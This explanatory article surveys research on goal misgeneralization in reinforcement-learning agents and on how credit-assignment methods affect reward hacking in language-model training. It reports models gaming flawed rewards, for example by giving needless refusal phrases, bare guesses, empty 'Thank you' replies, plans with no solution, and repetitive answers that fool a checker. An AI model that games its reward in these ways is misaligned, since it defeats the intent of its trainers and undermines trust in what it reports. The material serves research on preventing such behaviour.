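A little variety in training helped less in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner during training, the agent kept aiming for the corner unless the region was quite large.

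### A critic that valued the wall and an actor that ran through it

PPO trains both a policy and a critic, so Langosco and colleagues could check whether the two had learned the same wrong goal. They compared the critic's values for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

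They then made the end wall permeable. The actor had learned to move right, so it kept going and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had shared the critic's learned goal of reaching the wall, it would have stopped there or come back.

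A plausible explanation is that the two networks needed different information. Moving right was nearly always a good choice in training, so the actor had little use for information about the distance to the end of the level. The critic had to predict a discounted return, which rises as the coin gets closer, and the wall was a reliable sign that the coin was near.

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of specialization in Procgen, the set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They compared PPO agents whose actor and critic shared a representation with PPO agents in which each had its own. When the representations were separate, the actor's contained 20 percent less information about which training level the agent was in, while the critic's contained 35 percent more. The actor's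 also contained 23 percent more information about which action linked two successive states, while the critic's contained 48 percent less.

Their example of an assembly line shows why one representation may not suit both the actor and the critic. The actor accepts or rejects parts, so it needs to know only whether the current part is defective. The critic needs to know how many parts are left, because that determines the future reward, but this number is irrelevant to whether the current part should be accepted. Garcin and colleagues measured performance on new levels of the same games and did not test whether agents pursued wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic also shared most of their network, so their goals could differ without separate representations.

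An agent without a separate policy, such as a Q-learning agent, acts directly on its learned values. If those values resembled the CoinRun critic's, the agent would stop at the permeable wall. This prediction is uncertain because the critic estimated the value of states, while a Q-learning agent compares actions. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, a coin 50 moves away is worth about 9.5, and stepping right is worth only about 0.02 more than stepping left. A critic could make larger errors than that and still be a useful baseline for PPO, but the same errors could reverse a Q-learning agent's choice. To choose well, a Q-network must represent both how much reward lies ahead and which action leads to it, so it might not generalize like a PPO agent's actor or its critic.

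A Q-learning agent would also collect different experience and tend to overestimate the value of uncertain actions. Langosco and colleagues tested the permeable wall in one game, with one architecture and one λ value (0.95). They showed that two networks trained together can learn different goals, but they did not show which goal another learning method would produce.

### How training data narrow the choice of goals

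*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a gridworld where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster hits it. The agent can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

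Shields never earned a reward, so the agent could learn to seek them only because credit from avoided collisions reached the earlier step of picking one up. Similarly, in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, only opening chests earned reward, but agents trained with twice as many chests as keys kept collecting surplus keys when keys were plentiful. Methods that pass credit back at different speeds might therefore differ in how strongly an agent learns to value such intermediate steps, although neither experiment varied the method.

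Goal misgeneralization can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten arithmetic dialogues, each containing two unknown variables whose values the model had to request. When then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher responded, "What's 6?" The examples were consistent with both requesting missing values and always asking a question before answering. Gopher learned from them without a reward, so there was no reward to assign credit for.

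Agents trained with the same algorithm can resolve an ambiguity differently. Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following color over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained PPO agents with convolutional networks to find objects in mazes, but their agents tended to follow shape over color.

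Brown and Young trained 298 agents, some on one object and some on two in succession, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. An agent's first goal still affected its choices after training on the second object, even when the two objects shared no features. A comparison of credit-assignment methods would therefore have to give every agent the same training history, or the history could account for any difference between the methods.

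Changing the training objective can also change which goal an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that tries to minimize the largest gap on any level between the agent's return and the best possible return, whereas ordinary training maximizes the average return. The minimax objective gives weight to rare levels where the intended goal and its substitute require different behavior. Better results with this objective would not show that changing the estimator of the ordinary objective has the same effect.

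### Correcting the reward of a planner

The best argument for expecting planners to behave differently concerns changes to the reward. For example, a robot at a junction can reach a depot on its third move, either one worth 4 by turning left or one worth 2 by turning right. With γ = 0.9, turning left is worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 and turning right 1.62, so every method learns to turn left. The designer then corrects the left depot's reward from 4 to 1, which reduces the value of turning left to 0.81.

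The table shows how soon each kind of agent turns right if it always picks the higher value. The two learners use a step size of 0.5.

| Agent | Value of turning left just after the correction | Further trips to the left depot |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that uses the corrected reward | 0.81 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo | 3.24 | 2 |
| One-step TD | 3.24 | 7 |

The planner recomputes the value from the new reward, while the other two have stored the old value and must learn the new one from experience. If they practiced only the last move before the left depot, their value for turning left at the junction would stay at 3.24 however long they practiced.

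This advantage depends on the planner having the correct reward function. If the designer writes "10 for touching the coin" into a CoinRun planner, and its model predicts well enough, the planner should go to the coin wherever it lies. But many planners learn to predict reward from experience. A model that predicts reward at the end wall fits the original training levels as well as one that predicts reward at the coin. The planner would then have the same ambiguity as PPO, but in its reward model instead of its policy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that improving such a planner's predictions of what happens next could make matters worse, because it would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

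### Planners that keep the old goal

Learned planners often fail to adapt even when they observe the new reward. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) used the same rewards as the robot example. Agents first learned to reach a goal worth 4 rather than one worth 2. The researchers then cut the first reward to 1 and confined the agents to a small area around that goal for further practice. To do well from other starting points, an agent had to combine the new reward with its older knowledge of the rest of the environment.

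In a gridworld, three planners did equally well before the change, but only one adapted to it. This planner predicted one step at a time and updated the values of randomly chosen states. The second used the same kind of model but updated only the state it was in, so values outside the practice area stayed out of date. The third predicted two steps ahead as if it would keep following its old policy.

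The model-free learner, Sarsa(λ), kept heading for the devalued goal and earned a reward of 1. It still scored higher than the two planners that failed, which mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two deep learning systems that plan with learned models, on a simulated robot arm, and neither adapted. When the systems kept their old recordings, they continued to learn the old reward from them. Clearing the recordings let the networks learn the new reward, but they forgot the rewards elsewhere.

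*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) presents a remedy for this problem. When the program adds a new recording, it deletes only the old recordings of similar states. Deep planners, including versions of PlaNet and DreamerV2, adapted much better with this change. A designer who could replace the reward function directly would avoid the problem of old recordings, but a planner that relies on stored values might still pursue the old goal.

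### Planning inside model-free networks

Model-free training does not rule out planning, because a network can learn to plan internally. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its training method. Their proof offers the agent choices between two goals. Its first action reveals which goal it is more likely to achieve, and enough of these choices reveal the probability P that an action leads to a particular state. The error in the recovered probability is at most

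√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here *n* is the largest number of subgoals in a task, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is 0.5 and *n* is 51, the error is at most 0.10 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully. It does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that the behavior of such an agent, even an optimal one, may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

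The theorem covers agents that receive a goal as input and can pursue many goals. The CoinRun agent had no such input and was trained on a single reward, so the theorem does not show that it contained a world model. Richens and colleagues also note that an agent may contain a model without using it to plan.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of planning in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and can make mistakes it cannot undo. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they examined a model-free agent trained on 250 million moves, using simple classifiers to predict from its network where it would walk and in which direction it would push each box. The predicted routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, which gave the network more time to compute. In some cases the network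 appeared to plan a route, detect that it was blocked and replace it.

To test whether these plans controlled behavior, the researchers altered the network's activity in puzzles where the agent normally took the shorter of two routes. The changes made it solve the puzzle by walking the longer route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the network layer, compared with 28 to 34 percent for random changes of similar size. For routes along which the agent pushed a box, the changes worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random changes.

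Other work on Sokoban supports this. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found plans that predicted a network's actions about 50 steps ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism. The network extends routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, and when a route fails, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps.

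Internal planning weakens the claim that only explicit planners can work out new routes to a wrong goal, but it does not make a model-free agent respond to a corrected reward. The Sokoban agent sees the board but not the reward function, so a designer who changed the function would still have to retrain the agent. An agent that takes its goal as an input could switch goals immediately without an explicit planner. It might still misread the new goal, for example by treating "coin" as "end of the level".

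### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have run the same goal-misgeneralization test on Q-learning, policy-gradient and model-based agents. Brown and Young used only PPO and named Q-learning methods as important future work.

Brown and Young's mazes would suit a comparison of credit-assignment methods. They predicted the preferences of all 298 agents with one simple model, which estimates how strongly each feature, such as redness or a cross shape, attracts an agent after training. Researchers could train Q-learning agents and planners on the same sequences of objects, fit the model separately to each group, and see whether the estimates differ. They would need to compare agents that do equally well in training. They would also need to vary the random seed, since Brown and Young trained each agent only once.

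Repeating the permeable-wall test with a Q-learning agent would show whether an agent that acts on learned values stops where the PPO critic's value estimate was highest. A planner could be tested twice, once with a learned reward model and once with the correct reward function. If it went to the coin only with the correct function, its advantage would come from being given the goal, not from planning.

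## Language-model training that credits whole responses

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token is an action. Usually, the model gets a single reward after the last token, from a test, a written rule or a learned reward model. The training algorithm then has to use that one reward to assign credit to perhaps several hundred tokens.

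### One reward, hundreds of token updates

PPO trains a critic to predict the final reward from the text so far. In the version that Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, the advantage of the token at position *t* is a fading sum of TD errors:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

One set of experiments used γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95. At those values, the TD error at the end of a 200-token response counts toward the first token's credit with a weight of about 0.00003. Early tokens therefore get nearly all their credit from changes in the critic's predictions. If the prediction jumps after the words "I'm sorry", those words get the credit.

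RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, needs no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest. GRPO compares each response with the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

RLOO: Aᵢ = rᵢ − average of the other rewards

GRPO: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

Both methods give every token in response *i* the same advantage Aᵢ. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, has five components according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, including a loss that weights all tokens equally and a higher limit on how fast a token's probability can rise.

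The table shows the advantages in a group of eight when one response earns more than the other seven.

| Rewards | RLOO, best response | RLOO, others | GRPO, best response | GRPO, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 1, seven 0 | 1 | −0.14 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| One 0.1, seven 0 | 0.1 | −0.014 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| One 5, seven −1 | 6 | −0.86 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

GRPO's advantages are the same in every row because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward gap. Compared with RLOO, GRPO therefore reduces the effect of a very large reward and increases the effect of a tiny one.

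### What changes the objective

The baselines leave the objective unchanged, as in other policy-gradient methods. Subtracting a number *b* that doesn't depend on the response *y* changes the average update by

−b Σ π(y)∇ ln π(y) = −b Σ ∇π(y) = −b∇1 = 0

The sum covers all possible responses, whose probabilities always add up to 1. RLOO's baseline qualifies because it uses only the other responses' rewards, and the model sampled those responses independently. The group average includes the response's own reward, but subtracting it gives exactly (n − 1)/n times the RLOO advantage. With eight responses, the steps are one-eighth smaller and have the same average direction.

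Dividing by the standard deviation does change the objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyzed rewards that are either 0 or 1. If *p* is the probability that the model passes on a given prompt, the algorithms maximize the average over prompts of different functions of *p*:

REINFORCE: p

Fine-tuning on passing responses only: approximately ln p

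GRPO: approximately 2 arcsin √p

The slope of each function determines how much weight training gives a prompt. REINFORCE gives equal weight to prompts at p = 0.01 and p = 0.5. Fine-tuning on passing responses gives 50 times as much weight at 0.01 as at 0.5, and GRPO gives about five times as much when groups are large. With eight responses per group, an exact formula in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives a GRPO ratio of only about 1.4, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65.

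All three functions reach their maximum at *p* = 1, so a model that can pass on every prompt has the same optimum under each. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to plain *p*. The choice matters more when the model can't pass on every prompt or when training stops early. If a faulty test accepts an exploit that the model rarely tries, GRPO gives that prompt more weight than REINFORCE does.

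Clipping also changes the updates. PPO and GRPO compare a token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the response. Once a favored token's probability has risen by a set factor, typically 1.2, the token stops contributing to the update, so the average update is no longer the gradient of the expected reward. If each batch raised a token's probability by a factor of 1.2, going from 0.1 percent to 50 percent would take 35 batches, or 26 with the upper limit of 1.28 in Hugging Face's DAPO settings. Clipping can therefore delay a rare exploit, but it doesn't remove the incentive. It has no effect if the program makes only one update per batch, because the probabilities haven't changed when that update is computed.

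Response length also affects how much credit each token receives. The form of GRPO in *EFRame* (2025) divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. A failed response with an advantage of −1 then lowers each token's score by 0.1 if it is 10 tokens long, but by only 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Long failures are therefore penalized less per token than short ones, and short successes are reinforced more per token than long ones, even if length is not part of the reward. DAPO's loss removes this difference by giving every token the same weight.

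### A reward for one refusal phrase

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under an extreme flawed reward. They trained 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images. The reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for most other responses, whether or not the question was harmful. A near miss containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned +1.

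A larger model then judged responses to 500 test questions. It counted a needless refusal as hacking, but not a correct refusal of a harmful request. Across the three model sizes, GRPO's hacking rate was 48 to 53 percent and RLOO's was 67 to 68 percent. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2 percent at 2 billion parameters to 48.5 percent at 4 billion and 45.5 percent at 8 billion.

Yao and colleagues argue that GRPO's normalization dilutes extreme rewards, which slows both learning and exploitation, while RLOO passes them on efficiently. They attribute DAPO's improvement to its clipping, which they think larger models can use to keep their responses diverse.

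The first part of this explanation may mostly reflect step size. When one response in eight earns +5 and the rest earn −1, RLOO's updates are about 2.3 times as large as GRPO's. The gap was often wider, because responses lost another 0.5 for every five words beyond the first 15. If the other seven responses were 100 words long, each would score −9.5. RLOO's advantage for the refusal phrase would then rise to 14.5, while GRPO's would stay at 2.65. All three algorithms used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, so it did not correct for this difference.

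An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients, could cancel much of the gap in step size. It would not cancel a second difference, which is how the two methods apply the KL penalty that discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. Yao and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.04 throughout. Their RLOO runs subtracted the penalty from the reward, whereas the GRPO code that ModelScope documents for swift, the framework they appear to have used, adds it to the loss after normalization. Normalization therefore shrinks the reward but not the penalty. With rewards of +5 and −1, the penalty would count roughly two to three times as much relative to the reward under GRPO as under RLOO.

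The comparison also didn't compare the algorithms at equal proxy reward. At 2 billion parameters, RLOO's reward rose fastest and GRPO's slowest, and every run ended after two passes through 500 training questions. RLOO's hacking rate may have been nearly constant because it had reached a ceiling. A model that always gave the refusal phrase would be hacking only on the harmless questions, so its hacking rate could not rise much above the share of harmless questions in the test set. If that share was about two thirds, the RLOO models had finished learning the exploit while the GRPO models were still learning it.

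DAPO's results are harder to explain. According to the paper, DAPO shared all of GRPO's settings except its loss and clipping, which suggests that it used the same normalized advantages. Yet at 2 billion parameters it hacked as often as RLOO, so normalization alone did not protect the model. DAPO's clipping may also have been the same as GRPO's. Yao and colleagues list a single clipping range of 0.2 for DAPO, and a separate upper limit is an extra setting in Hugging Face's library. The library that inclusionAI's *grpo series* documents also clips symmetrically unless the user sets that limit. Yao and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so chance could account for some of the change in DAPO's hacking with model size.

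Dividing all the rewards by 6 would be an easy way to test the step-size explanation. GRPO's advantages would not change, but RLOO's advantage for a lone refusal would fall from 6 to 1. If step size caused the gap, GRPO should then learn the exploit first.

GRPO may be the quickest algorithm to exploit an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, even though it looked safest with a reward of +5. Li and colleagues simulated a simple policy with three actions, rewards of 0 and 1, and groups of eight. GRPO needed a median of 2,433 updates to choose the exploit 90 percent of the time, while Dr.GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, needed 7,258. RLOO should behave much like Dr.GRPO, since their advantages differ only by a factor of 7/8.

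### Different normalizations, same exploit

Li and colleagues also trained language models on mathematics problems with two rewards. The first was for correctness. The second went to any response under 200 tokens in one setting and to any negative final answer in the other, although only about 5 percent of the problems had a negative answer. They compared GRPO with Dr.GRPO and with MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately before adding them. All runs used the same starting model, data and training budget.

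The table shows the percentage of test problems that two Qwen3 models solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| GRPO, both rewards | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Dr.GRPO, both rewards | 17.4 | 21.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| MO-GRPO, both rewards | 15.1 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
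| GRPO, second reward only if correct | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

Under each reward, all three algorithms led to the same exploit. In the brevity setting, the models mostly gave a bare guess about nine tokens long. In the other setting, they gave negative answers at least 99.9 percent of the time. Theory predicts this for estimators that favor the same easy reward and train for long enough. But all three algorithms credit whole responses without a critic, so the experiment does not test bootstrapping.

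The last row reports a change to the reward instead of the advantage. The model earned the second reward only when its answer was also correct, and the exploits disappeared.

Giving the second reward less weight was less reliable, partly because of GRPO's normalization. Li and colleagues tried weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for a negative answer. When a problem is so hard that no response in a group is correct, the only possible rewards are 0 and 0.1. GRPO then computes the same advantages as it would for rewards of 0 and 1, as the second row of the table of advantages shows. After training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model still gave negative answers 99.9 percent of the time, while the 4-billion-parameter model did so only 4.1 percent of the time. The larger model may have avoided the exploit because its groups more often contained a correct answer.

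RLOO would give the faulty reward a tenth of the advantage in such a group, but the main experiments did not include an unnormalized method at this weight. Another option, available in Hugging Face's library, is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps a reward of 0.1 on one problem small beside a reward of 0.9 on another.

### When the critic fails

Fu and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence here on whether a critic matters. They used PPO, GRPO and a version of A2C without clipping to train four base models on human preferences about helpful dialogue, with a learned reward model as the proxy. Another language model judged how often each trained model's responses beat those it gave before reinforcement learning.

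In the table, "hacking" means the proxy reward rose while the win rate fell or stopped improving. "Collapse" means the proxy reward also fell sharply.

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Hacking | Hacking, then collapse | Mild late hacking |
| Gemma2-9B | Hacking, then collapse | Hacking, then collapse | Mild late hacking |
| Llama3.1-8B | Hacking, then collapse | Neither | Sustained hacking |
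| Qwen3-4B | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Only the algorithms with critics collapsed. These collapses are not reward hacking, because the proxy reward itself fell, which means training was failing at its own objective. Fu and colleagues trace the collapses to the critic. Very large rewards make returns vary more, so the critic predicts them badly, and its errors produce overly large policy updates.

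Passing the reward through an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1 prevented the collapses under PPO and A2C. The function made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic to stabilize. On Llama3.1-8B, GRPO still hacked the bounded reward, though less severely, and its final win rate was about 62 percent, compared with 52 percent without the function.

Most of the table is unsuitable for ranking the algorithms because their learning rates differed. On Llama3.1-8B, GRPO's learning rate was 20 times A2C's, which could explain why GRPO hacked the reward and A2C did not. The closest match is on Gemma2-9B, where PPO and GRPO used the same policy learning rate and the same amount of data. PPO's win rate fell to zero, while GRPO's declined only slightly late in training. This comparison is still imperfect because the two runs reached different proxy rewards.

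The comparison also included DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses and uses neither a critic nor a reward model during training. On Llama3.1-8B, it reached a lower proxy reward than GRPO but a win rate of about 74 percent. DPO does not optimize the reward model's score, so its advantage cannot be attributed to better credit assignment.

### Changing the parameters instead of the tokens

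Evolution strategies avoid token-level credit altogether, because they compare whole policies. For a language model, each variation is a copy with random noise added to its parameters, and the update is

θ ← θ + α × average of Zₙεₙ

Here εₙ is the noise in copy *n*, and Zₙ is that copy's reward, normalized across the group. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used 30 copies at a time to train models with up to 8 billion parameters. On an arithmetic puzzle, their method beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models they tried. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, reached 60.5 percent accuracy with their method, compared with 32.5 percent in the best GRPO run.

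Their claim of less reward hacking comes from a different and much smaller experiment. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on length:

R = −|length of response − length of shortest correct answer|

Training used two questions, whose shortest correct answers were "8" and "No". Any single character, correct or not, earned full reward on the first question. The researchers then tested the models on eight other questions, including one about the capital of France.

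The GRPO baseline sampled 30 responses per prompt, to match the 30 copies, and ran for 1,000 iterations with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Qiu and colleagues tried it without a KL penalty and with ten penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 1, using four random seeds for each setting. With no penalty or a coefficient of 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which evolution strategies never did, even without a penalty.

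A slightly stronger penalty also stopped GRPO from hacking, without lowering its reward. At a coefficient of 0.0167, GRPO's average reward was 0.911, compared with 0.889 and 0.919 for the evolution strategy's two best settings. The runs with weaker penalties averaged about 0.87, but those averages exclude the models that hacked, so the results don't show how much proxy reward the hacking models earned or how evolution strategies would behave at that level of proxy reward.

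Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, GRPO samples randomly at every token, which gives it many chances to find a strange symbol that happens to score well. Second, an evolution strategy maximizes the average reward of many slightly altered versions of a model, so it should avoid an exploit that stops working after a small change in the parameters. They present the mechanism as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

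If the second reason is right, the method changes the objective as well as how credit is assigned. It would then offer little protection against an exploit that still works after small changes to the model. In Langlois and Everitt's supervision test, an evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. A stronger test for language models would use more training questions, count hacked responses, and compare both methods at equal proxy reward throughout training.

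### Selecting responses without training

Best-of-*n* sampling assigns no credit, because it only selects among responses and never updates the model. In their 2022 comparison of it with PPO, Gao and colleagues fitted the true score, as judged by their larger reward model, with two curves. Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

Best-of-*n*: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

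The constants α and β differ between the methods. Both curves rise and then fall, so selection alone can overoptimize a flawed score. The curves' different shapes don't show that one method hacks more at a given reward, because KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing optimizers.

Davis and Recht later showed that if a program samples until it has a fixed number of passing responses and fine-tunes the model on them, the average update follows the gradient of ln p, where p is the model's probability of passing on a given prompt. Repeating this process is therefore a form of reinforcement learning that gives extra weight to prompts where the model rarely passes.

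Selection and training can still produce different behavior at the same proxy reward. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, the policy began with 42 percent exploits, 28 percent correct answers and 30 percent failures. Exploits and correct answers earned the same reward, and policy-gradient training reinforced whichever of the two was already more common. GRPO and Dr.GRPO both came to favor the exploit in all 300 runs.

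With a large *n*, best-of-*n* sampling from the same starting policy would almost always find a response that passes. If it broke ties at random, it would pick an exploit 60 percent of the time and a correct answer 40 percent. Training would also bring the proxy reward close to 1, but it would eventually remove nearly all the correct answers. The simulation had no KL penalty. With one, the optimal policy would keep the original 60 to 40 ratio of exploits to correct answers, because both earn the same reward and changing the ratio would only increase the penalty.

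## Language-model training that credits steps and turns

Process reward models score each step of a language model's reasoning. Developers train some of them on steps that people have marked right or wrong, which teaches the model to judge whether a step is correct. They train others by sampling many continuations from each step and counting how many reach the correct answer, which teaches the model to predict whether the solution will succeed from there.

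*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, treats process reward models as a form of credit assignment. These models score individual steps, but the credit each step gets also depends on how the training algorithm turns those scores into returns. The algorithm usually adds a step's score to the scores of all later steps, as ordinary training did in MONA's two-step experiments.

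### Adding the scores or taking the worst

Suppose a five-step solution starts well and then goes wrong. The table shows its scores and two ways of computing the undiscounted return.

| Step | Score | Sum of this and later scores | Min form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Before any baseline, the sum makes the two opening steps more likely, although they led to a failed solution. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed the min form instead. If *w* is the first step with the lowest score, the return is

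Gₜ = lowest score from step *t* onward, if t ≤ w

Gₜ = 0, if t > w

Every step up to the worst one shares the blame for it, and later steps get no credit either way. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues rescale the scores and then add them as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

As T approaches 0, all the weight moves to the worst step. At T = 0.1, the value they used, the two tied steps in the example would share the weight, and the fifth step would get −0.15 instead of 0.

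A nine-step response from their training runs shows the same problem with summed returns. The model spent three steps planning how to rotate a complex number and six steps doing it, with mistakes. The planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps had negative returns, including one the reward model scored at 0.90. An update based on these returns encourages the model to plan and discourages it from solving.

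### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues built their reward model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained it on PRM800K, a dataset of solutions in which people judged each step. The model did well on the usual measures, including ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. It scored 57.5 there, and the best earlier model in the comparison scored 56.5.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 8,000 competition mathematics problems, sampling eight responses per problem and computing advantages with RLOO. Some runs used only the process scores, and others used only a check of the final answer. A third group used process scores on every problem and answer checks on a random tenth of them, about 800.

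With the sum form, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without the answer checks. By step 80, the model averaged about 30 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5 percent before training. With the min form, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved model averaged 49.3 percent with process scores alone, about the same as 48.3 percent with answer checks alone. The runs with process scores needed about 30 percent as many steps to reach a given accuracy.

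The min form delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At step 270 of the run with process scores alone, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their experiments without answer checks. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the best average across five benchmarks to 53.3 percent. Most of that gain came from AMC23, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5 percent. The other four benchmarks averaged 46.0 percent with both rewards, 45.4 with process scores alone and 45.3 with answer checks alone, so the main benefit of the added checks was stability.

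Even training with both rewards collapsed, at step 365, when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards on Qwen2.5-7B. Just before the collapse, the model began writing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct, and this behavior became dominant within five updates. Withholding the reward from repetitive responses didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

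### Three exploits with different causes

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways their models exploited the process scores, and each came from a different part of the training setup.

Models exploited the return by planning a solution without carrying it out. When asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, one model listed seven steps, such as applying known identities and combining the results, but never put in a number. Each step looked sound, and the sum form of the return credited the opening steps for all the sound steps that followed.

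Models exploited the baseline by putting the whole solution into one step. The program split responses into steps at blank lines, so the models stopped writing them. In one version of the algorithm, the baseline was the average score per step of the other responses, multiplied by the number of steps remaining. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total score of 0.5. The first step of a one-step response has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while the first step of a ten-step response has an advantage of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Unlike an ordinary baseline, this one grew with the number of steps in the response, so it changed what training favored. A baseline computed per token and divided by the same maximum length for every response removed the problem.

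Some models exploited the reward model by replying "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or by writing nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score doesn't depend on whether anything follows. A polite remark gets a high score because it contains no error. This exploit appeared at step 270 and was the most common one when the models trained on process scores alone. Choosing between the sum and the minimum can't fix it, because the score itself is wrong.

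### Why the min form is a different objective

This is the clearest case so far of a credit rule changing which exploit a model learns. With the same reward model, training problems and starting model, the sum form led the model to plan without solving the problems, and the min form led it to give empty replies.

The two rules also have different objectives. One maximizes the expected total of the scores, and the other aims for the highest expected minimum. An invented example illustrates the difference by taking the five-step solution from the first table, adding five trivial steps worth 0.5 each to the end, and then replacing the whole solution with a single empty remark worth 0.5.

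| How the scores combine | Original solution | With five trivial steps | Empty remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Last step only | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Padding gets the highest reward when the step scores are summed, but it adds nothing when the reward is the minimum score. The empty remark then gets the highest reward, and it would even beat a correct solution whose weakest step scored 0.4. More training would not make the two rules agree, as it should if they were different estimators of the same quantity.

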